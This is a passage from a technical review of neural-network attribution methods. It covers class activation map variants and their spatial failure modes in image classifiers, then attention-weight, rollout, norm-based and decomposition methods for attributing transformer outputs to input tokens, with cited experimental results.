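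In 2015 some popular networks, including AlexNet and VGGnet, ended in several dense layers, in which every unit takes all the previous layer's activations as input. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a new convolutional layer, average pooling and one linear layer, and trained the networks again. GoogLeNet already had a suitable ending, but they cut it back to an earlier layer and added the same new layers to get a map of 14 by 14 positions instead of 7 by 7. In most cases these changes lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. To locate objects, they drew a box around the largest region above 20% of the map's maximum. With five guesses per image, their version of GoogLeNet failed to name and locate the object in 43.0% of images, against 50.6% for boxes drawn from plain gradients in the original GoogLeNet. Training used no boxes. This is good evidence that the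 network usually relies on the object itself, but it doesn't test whether the map is right when the network relies on something else.

The displayed heat map is no longer the exact sum, because software usually sets negative values to zero and divides by the largest value. This turns (5, −2) into (1, 0) and loses both the total and the evidence against the class. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) also points out that adding the same constant to every class's map changes the heat map but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. CAM therefore violates implementation invariance, and the resulting change in the heat map doesn't help explain how the network reached its answer. Rescaling the map from its minimum to its maximum removes this defect.

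CALM trains the network to output, for each position, the probability that the decisive cue is there and that the class is correct. These values have a clear meaning because they add up to the class probability, but the method loses some accuracy. The values also still correspond to positions in a feature map rather than to pixels.

### From map positions to image positions

The last feature map is typically a 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 grid. Zhou and colleagues enlarge the CAM to the size of the image, and later methods do the same. Enlarging it this way assumes that an activation at the top left of the map describes the top left of the photograph, but the derivation doesn't support this assumption.

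The receptive field of a position in the map is the part of the image that can affect it. *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (2022) gives the example of a network that turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a map of 4 by 4. Each position has a receptive field of 200 by 200 pixels, and neighbouring fields are 8 pixels apart. Enlarging the map to the size of the image gives each position a square of about 56 by 56 pixels, less than a tenth of the area that can affect it. All 16 fields also share the central 176 by 176 pixels, so an object there can affect every position in the map. The positions correspond exactly to these fields only if the layers don't pad their inputs with extra border values.

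A network might rely mostly on the centre of each receptive field, so a large field doesn't prove the assumption false. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, accept enlarging the map on the grounds that typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) is more sceptical. Networks that label every pixel are explicitly trained to keep local content in place, but image classifiers aren't, so nothing guarantees that each position in the feature map corresponds to the same position in the image.

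Zhang and Günther (2026) tested the assumption in *FAME*. They picked one position in the final map, adjusted the image in many small gradient steps to push the activations at that position towards zero, and recorded which pixels changed. For a picture of a bear in the 101-layer classifier ResNet101, some positions depended on the head or an ear, and others on much of the body and the background. In face recognition, positions in a 34-layer network depended on fairly fixed local areas, but in deeper networks of 50 and 101 layers, positions in the top row of the map depended on the centre of the face.

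They show only a few images. The pixels that change are also those that lower the activations most easily, and other pixels may have helped produce those activations. Still, this is direct evidence against the assumption in deep networks, and there is little support for the assumption beyond the fact that convolution tends to keep neighbours together.

Training can make the assumption closer to true. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) studies networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with learned prototypes. Its training method passes each image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and rewards matching activation maps. The method doesn't help explain a network that has already been trained.

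### Choosing the weights

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for a particular ending. They take the derivative of the logit $y^c$ with respect to every activation $A^k_{ij}$ in channel $k$ and average over the $Z$ positions:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

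The ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. If only average pooling and one linear layer follow the chosen layer, the derivative is the same at every position of a channel and proportional to $w_k^c$, so Grad-CAM gives the same heat map as CAM. In other networks, the weight is a linear approximation to everything after the chosen layer. Grad-CAM needs no retraining and only one forward pass and a partial backward pass. On an unmodified VGG-16, it located objects about as well as CAM did on a retrained version whose classification error was 3 percentage points higher.

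*Grad-CAM++* (2017) keeps only the positive derivatives and replaces the plain average with a weighted one, using second and third derivatives to set the weights. According to *FD-CAM* (2022), this works better on images with several objects, but higher-order derivatives can be unstable to compute.

Other methods drop derivatives because of saturation. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the channel over an animal's head had the largest Grad-CAM weight. Keeping only the region highlighted by that channel raised the class score less than doing the same for two lower-weighted channels. **Score-CAM** uses this kind of check to set the weights. It enlarges each channel's map, scales it to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it and runs the network again. A softmax over the resulting scores gives the weights.

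The method now relies on the assumption about positions twice, because it also uses the enlarged map as the mask. If a channel's activations come from somewhere else in the image, the mask keeps the wrong pixels, which makes the weight wrong too. The softmax also makes every weight positive, so even a channel that counts against the class adds heat wherever it is active.

**Ablation-CAM** sets one channel at a time to zero, without changing the image, and recomputes the output. The fractional drop in the score becomes that channel's weight. Like Score-CAM, it needs one rerun per channel, or 512 for the last block of VGG16.

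Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, observe that this measures a channel's effect only when all the others are present. They instead use the channels' Shapley values, replacing absent channels with zeros. Calculating these values exactly is infeasible for hundreds of channels, so their **LIFT-CAM** estimates them with DeepLIFT in a single backward pass. The estimate is exact if the layers after the feature maps are linear.

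The Shapley values satisfy completeness over channels, but the heat map built from them doesn't satisfy completeness. With average pooling and one linear layer, the only case where CAM is exact, a channel's Shapley value is its classifier weight times its total activation. LIFT-CAM multiplies the channel's map by that value, so it counts the activation twice. If two channels have equal classifier weights and total activations of 1 and 3, CAM weights their maps equally. LIFT-CAM and Ablation-CAM both give the second map three times the weight of the first, so neither reproduces CAM's heat map.

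The original CAM uses only recorded activations and trained weights. Most of its successors are hybrids that take the shapes in the heat map from recorded activations and use derivatives or reruns of the network to weight each shape. *FD-CAM* uses both derivatives and reruns.

### One weight for a whole channel

Suppose a network has a single channel with two positions, whose activations are 2 at the top and 4 at the bottom. The classifier's score depends only on the top activation, with weight 1, so the score is 2. The derivatives of the score with respect to the two activations are 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by this average, so its map is (1, 2), with twice as much heat at the bottom even though the bottom activation doesn't affect the score.

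A better estimate of the channel's importance doesn't help, because multiplying the whole channel by any positive number leaves the bottom twice as hot as the top. Removing the channel takes away the whole score, so Ablation-CAM gives it weight 1 and the map is (2, 4). Score-CAM gives the same map, because the softmax weight of a single channel is always 1. LIFT-CAM gives (4, 8). XGrad-CAM, a variant designed to come close to completeness, averages the derivatives in proportion to the activations, which gives a weight of one third and a map of (2/3, 4/3). That map adds up to exactly 2 but still puts most of the credit in the wrong place.

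Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, write the family's general formula so that a weight may be either one number or a grid of numbers. Draelos and Carin's **HiResCAM** uses a grid. It multiplies each activation by its own derivative before adding up the channels:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k\Big).$$

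This is gradient times input, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. In the example, it gives (2, 0). Reruns that test one position at a time can give the same result. Recipro-CAM, described in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023), keeps the activations at one position, sets all the others to zero and records the score, which is 2 for the top and 0 for the bottom. The error therefore comes from giving each channel a single weight, whether that weight is computed from derivatives or from reruns.

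If a network flattens its last feature maps and ends in one linear layer, the derivative at each position is the weight there. The values in HiResCAM's map, before the ReLU, then add up to the logit, apart from a constant. Draelos and Carin prove the guarantee only for such networks, which include those with average pooling. For networks that end in several dense layers, such as VGG16, they know of no gradient method with a comparable guarantee.

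They measured the difference on two networks that they had modified to end in one linear layer without pooling. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the exact ones for all 20 object classes, by average distances between 0.63 and 3.03 on the ResNet-34 variant. HiResCAM's distance is zero by construction, because its own map is the reference. In a crowdsourced comparison of 250 pairs of maps, workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes, so people who judge heat maps by eye may well prefer the less accurate one. Grad-CAM also overlapped the true object outlines slightly better, at 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet-34 variant.

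### Heat where the network reads nothing

The numbers in the two-position example are invented, but *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) shows that the same failure occurs in a working classifier. The paper begins with a theorem about an untrained classifier.

Their theoretical network takes a greyscale image and has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small block) and one linear layer. All the linear weights for the lower half of the pooled maps are zero. The remaining weights and the filter values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

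$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{GC}_{i,j}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2 ,$$

where the feature maps measure $h \times w$ before pooling and $h' \times w'$ after it, and $m$ is the patch of the image under the filter.

In the proof, each channel's Grad-CAM weight is an average of the random linear weights, so it is normal with mean zero. For fixed filters, the weighted sum of activations at a position is also normal with mean zero, and its variance grows with the squared activations there. The final ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the average becomes positive. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far below its mean, gives the lower bound and the number 20.

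The bound doesn't depend on whether the position lies in the upper or lower half. Any patch that isn't completely black gets a positive expected score, whether or not the network uses it. But the score before the ReLU averages zero, so a given position gets a positive score in only about half of all random networks. The theorem shows that Grad-CAM's scores don't reflect the mask in an untrained network with a simple ending. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify studying this case by citing results that some networks stay close to their initial weights during training, but those results are a weak basis for conclusions about an ordinary image classifier.

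The experiment is more convincing. They modified VGG16 so that its last feature maps measure 14 by 14, and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the first dense layer. Pixels low in the image can still affect the upper rows, because each convolution spreads information between neighbouring positions. By tracing this spread back, they found that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, cannot affect the output. After training on ImageNet, the masked network had the right class among its top five predictions for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% without the mask.

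Next they made two sets of 100 images, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. In each STACK-MIX image, the top 170 rows come from one ImageNet photograph and the bottom 54 from another of the same class. For STACK-GEN, they prompted the image generator DALL·E 3 for one animal stacked on top of another of its kind, then cropped the images so that the lower animal was mostly in the unused zone. For each heat map, they divided the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the values in that zone by the norm of the whole map. The table gives the averages and standard deviations of this ratio in percent.

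| Method | What sets the weights | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average derivative | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted average of positive derivatives | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average derivative, in proportion to activation | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Score-CAM | Reruns on masked images | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | Reruns without the channel | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
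| Opti-CAM | Search for the weights whose map works best as a mask | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the activations, whatever the class | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |
| HiResCAM | Derivative at each position | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The correct value is zero, and a uniform map would score about 49%. Because the measure compares norms, Grad-CAM's 22.7% corresponds to about 5% of the map's sum of squares. Most of the heat is on parts of the image that could have influenced the answer, but a user would still see some on an animal that had no influence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues didn't test LIFT-CAM, but it also gives each channel a single weight, so nothing prevents it from making the same error.

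Despite its perfect score, HiResCAM misses pixels that can affect the output. The derivatives for the bottom nine rows are zero, so its map is blank there, and after enlargement the blank area covers 61% of the image. Only 24% of the image has no influence on the output. Another 37% is blank even though its pixels can affect the output through positions higher up in the map. Weighting each position separately corrects the first error but does nothing to correct the error from enlargement.

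This failure cannot occur at the last layer of a network with average pooling and one linear layer, because every position in a channel has the same weight there, so Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and CAM coincide. Standard ResNets and DenseNets have this design, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave ResNet-like networks to future work. Their images are also unusually hard, since two animals of the same class activate the same channels in the part of the image the network uses and the part it doesn't. They tested only one network, with a mask made by hand, and measured heat only in the unused part, not errors elsewhere.

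Later work suggests that the problem is not limited to masked networks. Zhang and Günther studied face recognition networks that flatten their last feature maps instead of averaging them, and Grad-CAM's heat maps for these networks looked spatially inconsistent. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), a variant, weights gradients by position and combines maps from several layers. But plain Grad-CAM is still commonly used as evidence of what a network relies on. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) uses it this way after a deletion test in which it clearly beat random order, but in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) it did no better than random order.

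Heat maps can be checked without deletion by planting a cue in the training images. An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a classifier on images with a 5-by-5-pixel marker in one corner, so that the classifier learns to use the marker as a shortcut. On marked test images, Grad-CAM's hottest point falls on the marker every time, and the plain gradient's does 96% of the time. On clean images, Grad-CAM's hottest point still falls in that corner 92% of the time, against 56% for the plain gradient. The textbook counts this as a success because the network depends on the corner whether or not the marker is there. That is fair for auditing the network, but the map is a doubtful explanation of a single clean image, since it marks evidence for the class where the cue is missing.

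## What can a transformer's attention weights and hidden states say about its input tokens?

An attention weight is the proportion in which one head mixes in the value vector at a given position. Reading it as the importance of the word at that position assumes that the vector still represents that word, that the value vectors are about equally large, and that what the head copies affects the output. The first assumption is similar to the one behind enlarging a class activation map, which is accurate only if each position in the feature map corresponds to the same place in the photograph. All three assumptions can fail, and most methods based on attention weights try to correct for at least one of these failures.

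### The dispute of 2019

Before transformers became standard, many text classifiers were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, with a single attention layer near the end. Jain and Wallace (2019) studied mainly these networks in *Attention is not Explanation*. The attention layer gives the hidden state $h_t$ at each position a weight $\alpha_t$, and the classifier receives only the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

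They first compared the ranking of words by attention with the rankings by gradient and by leaving out one word at a time. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For IMDB film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leaving words out. For newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, both averages were around 0.1.

"Attention is not Explanation" reports experiments that changed a network's attention weights but kept its hidden states fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely moved the prediction. The paper also describes a search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. In a negative review containing the words "what a waste of time", the original weights emphasised "waste" and the replacement weights emphasised "was",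 but the network's output was 0.01 with both. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in them were strong evidence for the diagnosis, and changing the weights did change the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had set the replacement weights by hand, separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained network would produce such weights. The average IMDB review has 179 words, and there are many ways to combine 179 hidden states into the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

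They first checked whether the networks needed attention at all. When they forced all the weights to be equal, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on a news classification task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights on that task reveals little. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Next, they used the learned weights in a simpler model that processes every word separately. On IMDB, this model scored 0.905 with the recurrent network's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. The learned weights therefore tend to pick out informative words.

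Finally, they trained a second network to imitate the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. On IMDB, the two networks' attention weights diverged by an average of 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Their predictions differed by only 0.022 on average, and the second network scored 0.905, about the same as the original. When they put the second network's attention weights into the simpler model, the score dropped to 0.700.

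Both pairs of researchers found that a network can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation. Their own evidence supports attention weights as plausible highlights, but a network can evidently classify just as well with most of its attention on other positions.

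However, the second network isn't a strict counterexample. It may reach the same answers through different internal computations, like the two networks that read features A and B in a different order, and in that case its weights aren't evidence about the original network. Jain and Wallace's replacement test is more direct in this respect, though they admit that the attention layer might never have produced the weights they substituted. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that copying the first network's mistakes as well as its correct answers narrows the search for different weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the training method failed to produce different weights on two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

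For transformers, there is a proof that the weights aren't always unique. Suppose three tokens have value vectors consisting of one number each: 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both produce 2. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, write a head's output as $AT$, where $A$ holds the weights and the rows of $T$ are the transformed value vectors. If there are more tokens than entries in a value vector, then some nonzero $\tilde A$ satisfies $\tilde A T = 0$, so that

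$$(A + \tilde A)\,T = AT.$$

The new weights must also sum to one, which removes one more dimension, and they must stay positive, which they do if $\tilde A$ is small enough. In BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, value vectors have 64 entries, so the proof covers texts of at least 66 tokens, but not the 14-token sentence about John and Mary.

### What the vector at a position contains

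In the networks that Jain and Wallace studied, each hidden state depends on its own word and the surrounding ones. They suspected this was why attention agreed so poorly with gradients. When they used an encoder that processes each word separately, the average τ for IMDB rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

Transformers mix tokens repeatedly. A head in layer 7 that puts most of its weight on "gave" may be copying information about "John" and "Mary" that earlier layers moved there. Brunner and colleagues measured this in BERT with derivatives. Let $e_j^\ell$ be the vector at position $j$ after layer $\ell$, and $x_i$ the embedding of input token $i$. The share of token $i$ in that vector is

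$$c_{i,j}^{\ell} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^\ell / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^\ell / \partial x_k \rVert}.$$

In 408 examples averaging 58 tokens, a token's median share of the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

Equal shares would be about 1.7% in a text of average length, so a token usually still matters more to its own position than any other token does. Brunner and colleagues recovered the original token from the last layer's vector in 93% of cases, using only a learned linear map and a search for the nearest token in the sentence. So a vector can identify its token and still depend mostly on other tokens. The shares are computed from derivatives, which means they measure sensitivity rather than content and are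 subject to the problem of saturation, but they are still good evidence against labelling a middle-layer attention weight with the word at that position.

### Multiplying the weights through the layers

Attention rollout is a simple correction for mixing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average each layer's attention weights over its heads to get a matrix $A_\ell$. They assume that half of each new vector comes from attention and half from the residual connection, which carries the old vector forward, and then multiply the layers together:

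$$\hat A_\ell = \tfrac12 A_\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots \hat A_1.$$

Take two tokens and two identical layers. The first token attends only to itself, as it must in a model like GPT-2, and the second has attention weights (0.6, 0.4). Averaging in the residual connection changes the second token's weights to (0.3, 0.7). Then

$$\hat A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.51 & 0.49 \end{pmatrix}.$$

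The first token's share in the second position is 0.30 after one layer and 0.51 after two. Of the 0.51, 0.30 comes directly from the first position in the upper layer. The other $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ comes through the second position, which the first token had already reached in the lower layer.

Abnar and Zuidema's alternative, attention flow, treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each input token to the final vector. A route carries only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the first token has two routes with a capacity of 0.3 each, for a total of 0.6, and the second token has one route with a capacity of 0.7. These scores needn't sum to one, and computing them takes much longer for long texts.

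Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word token and compared the resulting drops in probability with the attention scores. The rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights. On a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, they compared the attention scores with gradients instead, and none of the three correlations was above 0.14.

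Rollout still uses only attention weights. It assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, and running it doesn't require checking this assumption. Its scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a token supports the prediction or counts against it.

### Adding the rest of the layer

A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09. A weight of 0.1 on one of length 5 adds 0.5. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of what the head actually adds. If $f(x_j)$ is the value vector at position $j$ after multiplication by the head's output matrix, the score is

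$$\lVert \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j) \rVert.$$

This covers the head but not the residual connections, the MLP or the normalisation steps. BERT normalises twice per layer, after adding the attention output and again after adding the MLP output. Kobayashi's group later included the first residual connection and the first normalisation. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) added the second residual connection and the second normalisation. It left out the MLP's direct effect because the MLP is nonlinear, so its output can't be split into one part per token in the same way. To get scores for the whole model, it multiplied the layers' score matrices together, as in rollout.

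Length alone ignores direction. Suppose one token adds 5 to a quantity and another adds −2, for a total of 3. Lengths give the second token 29% of the credit, although it pulled against the result. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, give more credit to a contribution the closer it is to the total. Their method is called ALTI. With $y_i$ the output of the attention block after the first normalisation and $T_i(x_j)$ the part of it that came from position $j$, the unnormalised score is

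$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. In the example, the first token gets $3 - 2 = 1$ and the second gets $\max(0,\, 3 - 5) = 0$. The opposing token no longer gets credit, but its opposition disappears from the scores too.

**Value Zeroing** is a small perturbation experiment inside the network that avoids splitting the layer's output. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) set one token's value vector to zero in every head, keep the attention weights fixed and recompute the layer, including its MLP. The score is the cosine distance between the old and new output vectors, which measures their change in direction. The input stays the same, so the layer still receives the vectors from the clean run, but its MLP may receive an unusual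 vector once one value is missing.

| Method | What it takes into account | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Attention weights, with a fixed half for the residual connection | Value vectors, normalisation, MLP |
| Vector norms (2020) | Attention weights, value vectors, output matrix | Residual connections, normalisation, MLP |
| GlobEnc | The above, both residual connections and both normalisations | Direct effect of the MLP |
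| ALTI | Attention weights, value vectors, output matrix, first residual connection and first normalisation | MLP, second residual connection, second normalisation |
| Value Zeroing | Everything within one layer | How later layers respond to the change |

These methods estimate how much each input token contributed to the final hidden vector. They leave out the layer that turns this vector into logits, so the estimate is the same for every possible answer.

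Including more components doesn't guarantee a better score. Modarressi and colleagues compared their variants with gradient times input on a sentiment task. The rank correlation was 0.44 with vector norms alone. Adding the first residual connection raised it to 0.73, adding the first normalisation lowered it to −0.21, and adding the second normalisation raised it to 0.77. Ferrando and colleagues found that the second normalisation made almost no difference to ALTI, and that the way the parts are scored mattered more. Using the same parts of the attention block on a similar task, they got a comprehensiveness of 0.134 when they scored each part by its vector length and 0.300 when they scored it by its closeness to the total.

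### Attention sinks and oversized activations

The sudden fall to −0.21 is probably related to a few extreme weights in normalisation, which multiplies each entry of a vector by a trained weight. Modarressi and colleagues found that the extreme weights in BERT's two normalisation steps tend to have opposite effects. Including only the first step would then exaggerate differences that the second partly cancels.

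Extreme entries also occur in the hidden vectors, and they distort Euclidean length because it is computed from squared entries. If a vector has 99 entries of size 1 and one of size 30, the large entry makes up 90% of the squared length but only 23% of the sum of absolute values. This is one reason ALTI uses absolute values. On IMDB reviews, switching from Euclidean distance to absolute values raised ALTI's comprehensiveness from 0.203 to 0.266 for RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, and from 0.286 to 0.308 for BERT.

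Attention sinks, which are tokens that receive large weights regardless of their content, cause a different error. In BERT, the token that separates two passages is a sink in many heads, and full stops and commas also receive large weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the separator's weight and the length of its transformed value vector, so heads that gave it a large weight usually copied little from it. They interpret such attention as a way for a head to do nothing. Similarly, Brunner and colleagues found that the separator's peak in the middle layers disappeared when they subtracted the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output.

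Rollout compounds the error. In the two-token example, if the first token is a sink with a value vector close to zero, it contributes almost nothing, but rollout gives it $1 - 0.7^{12}$, or 98.6%, after 12 identical layers. Abnar and Zuidema warn of a related bias in models that read from left to right. Because information can't pass from later tokens to earlier ones, both rollout and flow favour the beginning of the text even without a sink, unless one corrects for the number of positions each token can attend to. Vector norms reduce the error from sinks only if the sinks' value vectors are short.

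### Scores for a particular answer

Two kinds of method bring in the answer. **NormXLogit**, by Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024), uses no attention weights. It takes the final hidden vector $x_i^L$ at each token's position, applies the model's output layer to it, and reads off the logit for the predicted class $\hat c$. It then multiplies this logit by the length of the token's input embedding $x_i^0$:

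$$\phi_i = \lVert x_i^0 \rVert_2 \cdot \mathrm{head}(x_i^L)_{\hat c}.$$

The method needs one forward pass and gives each token a separate positive or negative score for every class. The rationale is that important tokens end up with vectors similar to the one the classifier takes as input, and that rare, informative words tend to have embeddings with larger norms.

However, a text classifier usually uses the final vector at only one position, such as a special token at the beginning or the last token of the text. The final vectors at other positions don't affect its prediction, because no further layers could copy them. NormXLogit can therefore show that a position contains evidence for a class, but not that the classifier used the evidence from that position. Mixing makes this problem worse, because a neutral word can get a high score if its vector has absorbed the sentiment of its neighbours.

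Gradient-weighted attention connects attention weights to an answer through the derivative of a class's logit with respect to each weight. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) combines these gradients with relevance scores passed backwards through the network by the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation. The method removes negative contributions at every step and combines the layers into one map per class. Gradient weighting can discount an attention sink that doesn't affect the logit. But it also reintroduces the saturation problem of gradients, and removing negative contributions hides evidence against the class.

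### Comparisons with gradient methods

The papers that proposed these methods generally report that they beat gradients, but most of those results come from BERT and similar encoders, in which every token can attend to both earlier and later tokens. Most current language models are far larger and let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the rankings may not carry over.

Ferrando and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better) for BERT on two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, and on predicting whether a verb is singular or plural.

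| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.204 | 0.192 | 0.284 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

ALTI's lead is large, and it also had the best sufficiency on all three. Rollout did much worse than either gradient method.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested Value Zeroing on sentences in which one word determines the form of another, as "pictures" determines "do" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne". They replaced each token in turn and compared the resulting drops in probability with the scores. For BERT fine-tuned on the task, the rank correlation was 0.31 for Value Zeroing, higher than for any gradient method they tried, 0.19 for ALTI and −0.09 for GlobEnc. Even 0.31 is a weak correlation. GlobEnc's own paper reported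 a correlation of 0.77, but on a different task and with gradient times input as the comparison.

Mohebbi and colleagues also consider gradients unreliable for studying single layers, because the gradients highlighted the decisive word only in the early layers. Another explanation is that the gradient at "pictures" should shrink once attention has copied the information that the word is plural to the verb's position, since the vector left at "pictures" then matters less to the output. Value Zeroing measures what one layer copies between positions, while a gradient measures what still matters to the output from that layer onwards.

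Abbasi and colleagues found Value Zeroing unfaithful on SST-2 when they used rollout to combine its scores across layers. They suspect rollout is the cause, but also point to sentences such as "The movie is mediocre, maybe even bad." Removing only "mediocre" or only "bad" may barely change the prediction, as with features A and B.

The NormXLogit paper's own comparison includes a larger model that reads from left to right, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. It measures how much the predicted class's probability drops when the highest-scoring tokens are deleted from SST-2 sentences, averaged over several cut-offs. The average drop was 0.341 for NormXLogit, 0.216 to 0.236 for three gradient methods and 0.256 for a random order. NormXLogit also beat the gradient methods on BERT, with 0.423 against at most 0.367, but DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution through all the layers, reached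 0.574.

Outperforming gradient methods shows little when those methods do worse than chance. On Llama 2, ranking tokens by embedding length alone gave 0.299, although a token's embedding is the same in every sentence. The logits without the embedding lengths gave 0.341, the same as the full method, so the full method's advantage on Llama 2 came from the final hidden vectors. Those vectors evidently help find words whose deletion changes the answer, even though the classifier reads only one of them.

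## How can an output be divided exactly among the inputs by holding recorded values fixed?

Rollout and the methods built on it reduce each layer to a table of scores and then multiply the tables. A score has no direction, so two contributions that cancel in a later layer can both look important. An alternative is to keep the vectors. The vector at each position starts as the embedding of one token. If every later step were linear, one could send each token's part through the network separately and add up the results at the end, because applying a linear step to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and then adding.

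Holding certain recorded values fixed makes most of a transformer linear. With its attention weights fixed at their values from the clean run, an attention head only takes a weighted average of value vectors, which is a linear operation. Normalisation is also linear once its divisor is fixed. Each neuron in the MLP blocks (the units between the two matrix multiplications) combines contributions from several tokens into one activation, so the method also needs a rule for sharing that activation among the tokens. The logit is then a sum of terms, one for each input token.

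### One vector for each source token

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes this division during a single forward pass. Let $x_{i,m}$ be the part of the vector at position $i$ that comes from input token $m$. Before the first layer, $x_{i,m}$ is the token's embedding if $i = m$ and zero otherwise.

Normalisation, in the version that Meta's Llama models use, divides a vector by its root mean square (RMS) and multiplies each entry by a trained weight $\gamma$. Every part gets the recorded divisor of the whole vector:

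$$\tilde x_{i,m} = \gamma \odot \frac{x_{i,m}}{\mathrm{RMS}(x_i)}.$$

Attention then moves the parts between positions. With $A^h_{ij}$ the recorded weights of head $h$, and $W^h$ the product of its value and output matrices,

$$x'_{i,m} = x_{i,m} + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\,\tilde x_{j,m}\,W^h.$$

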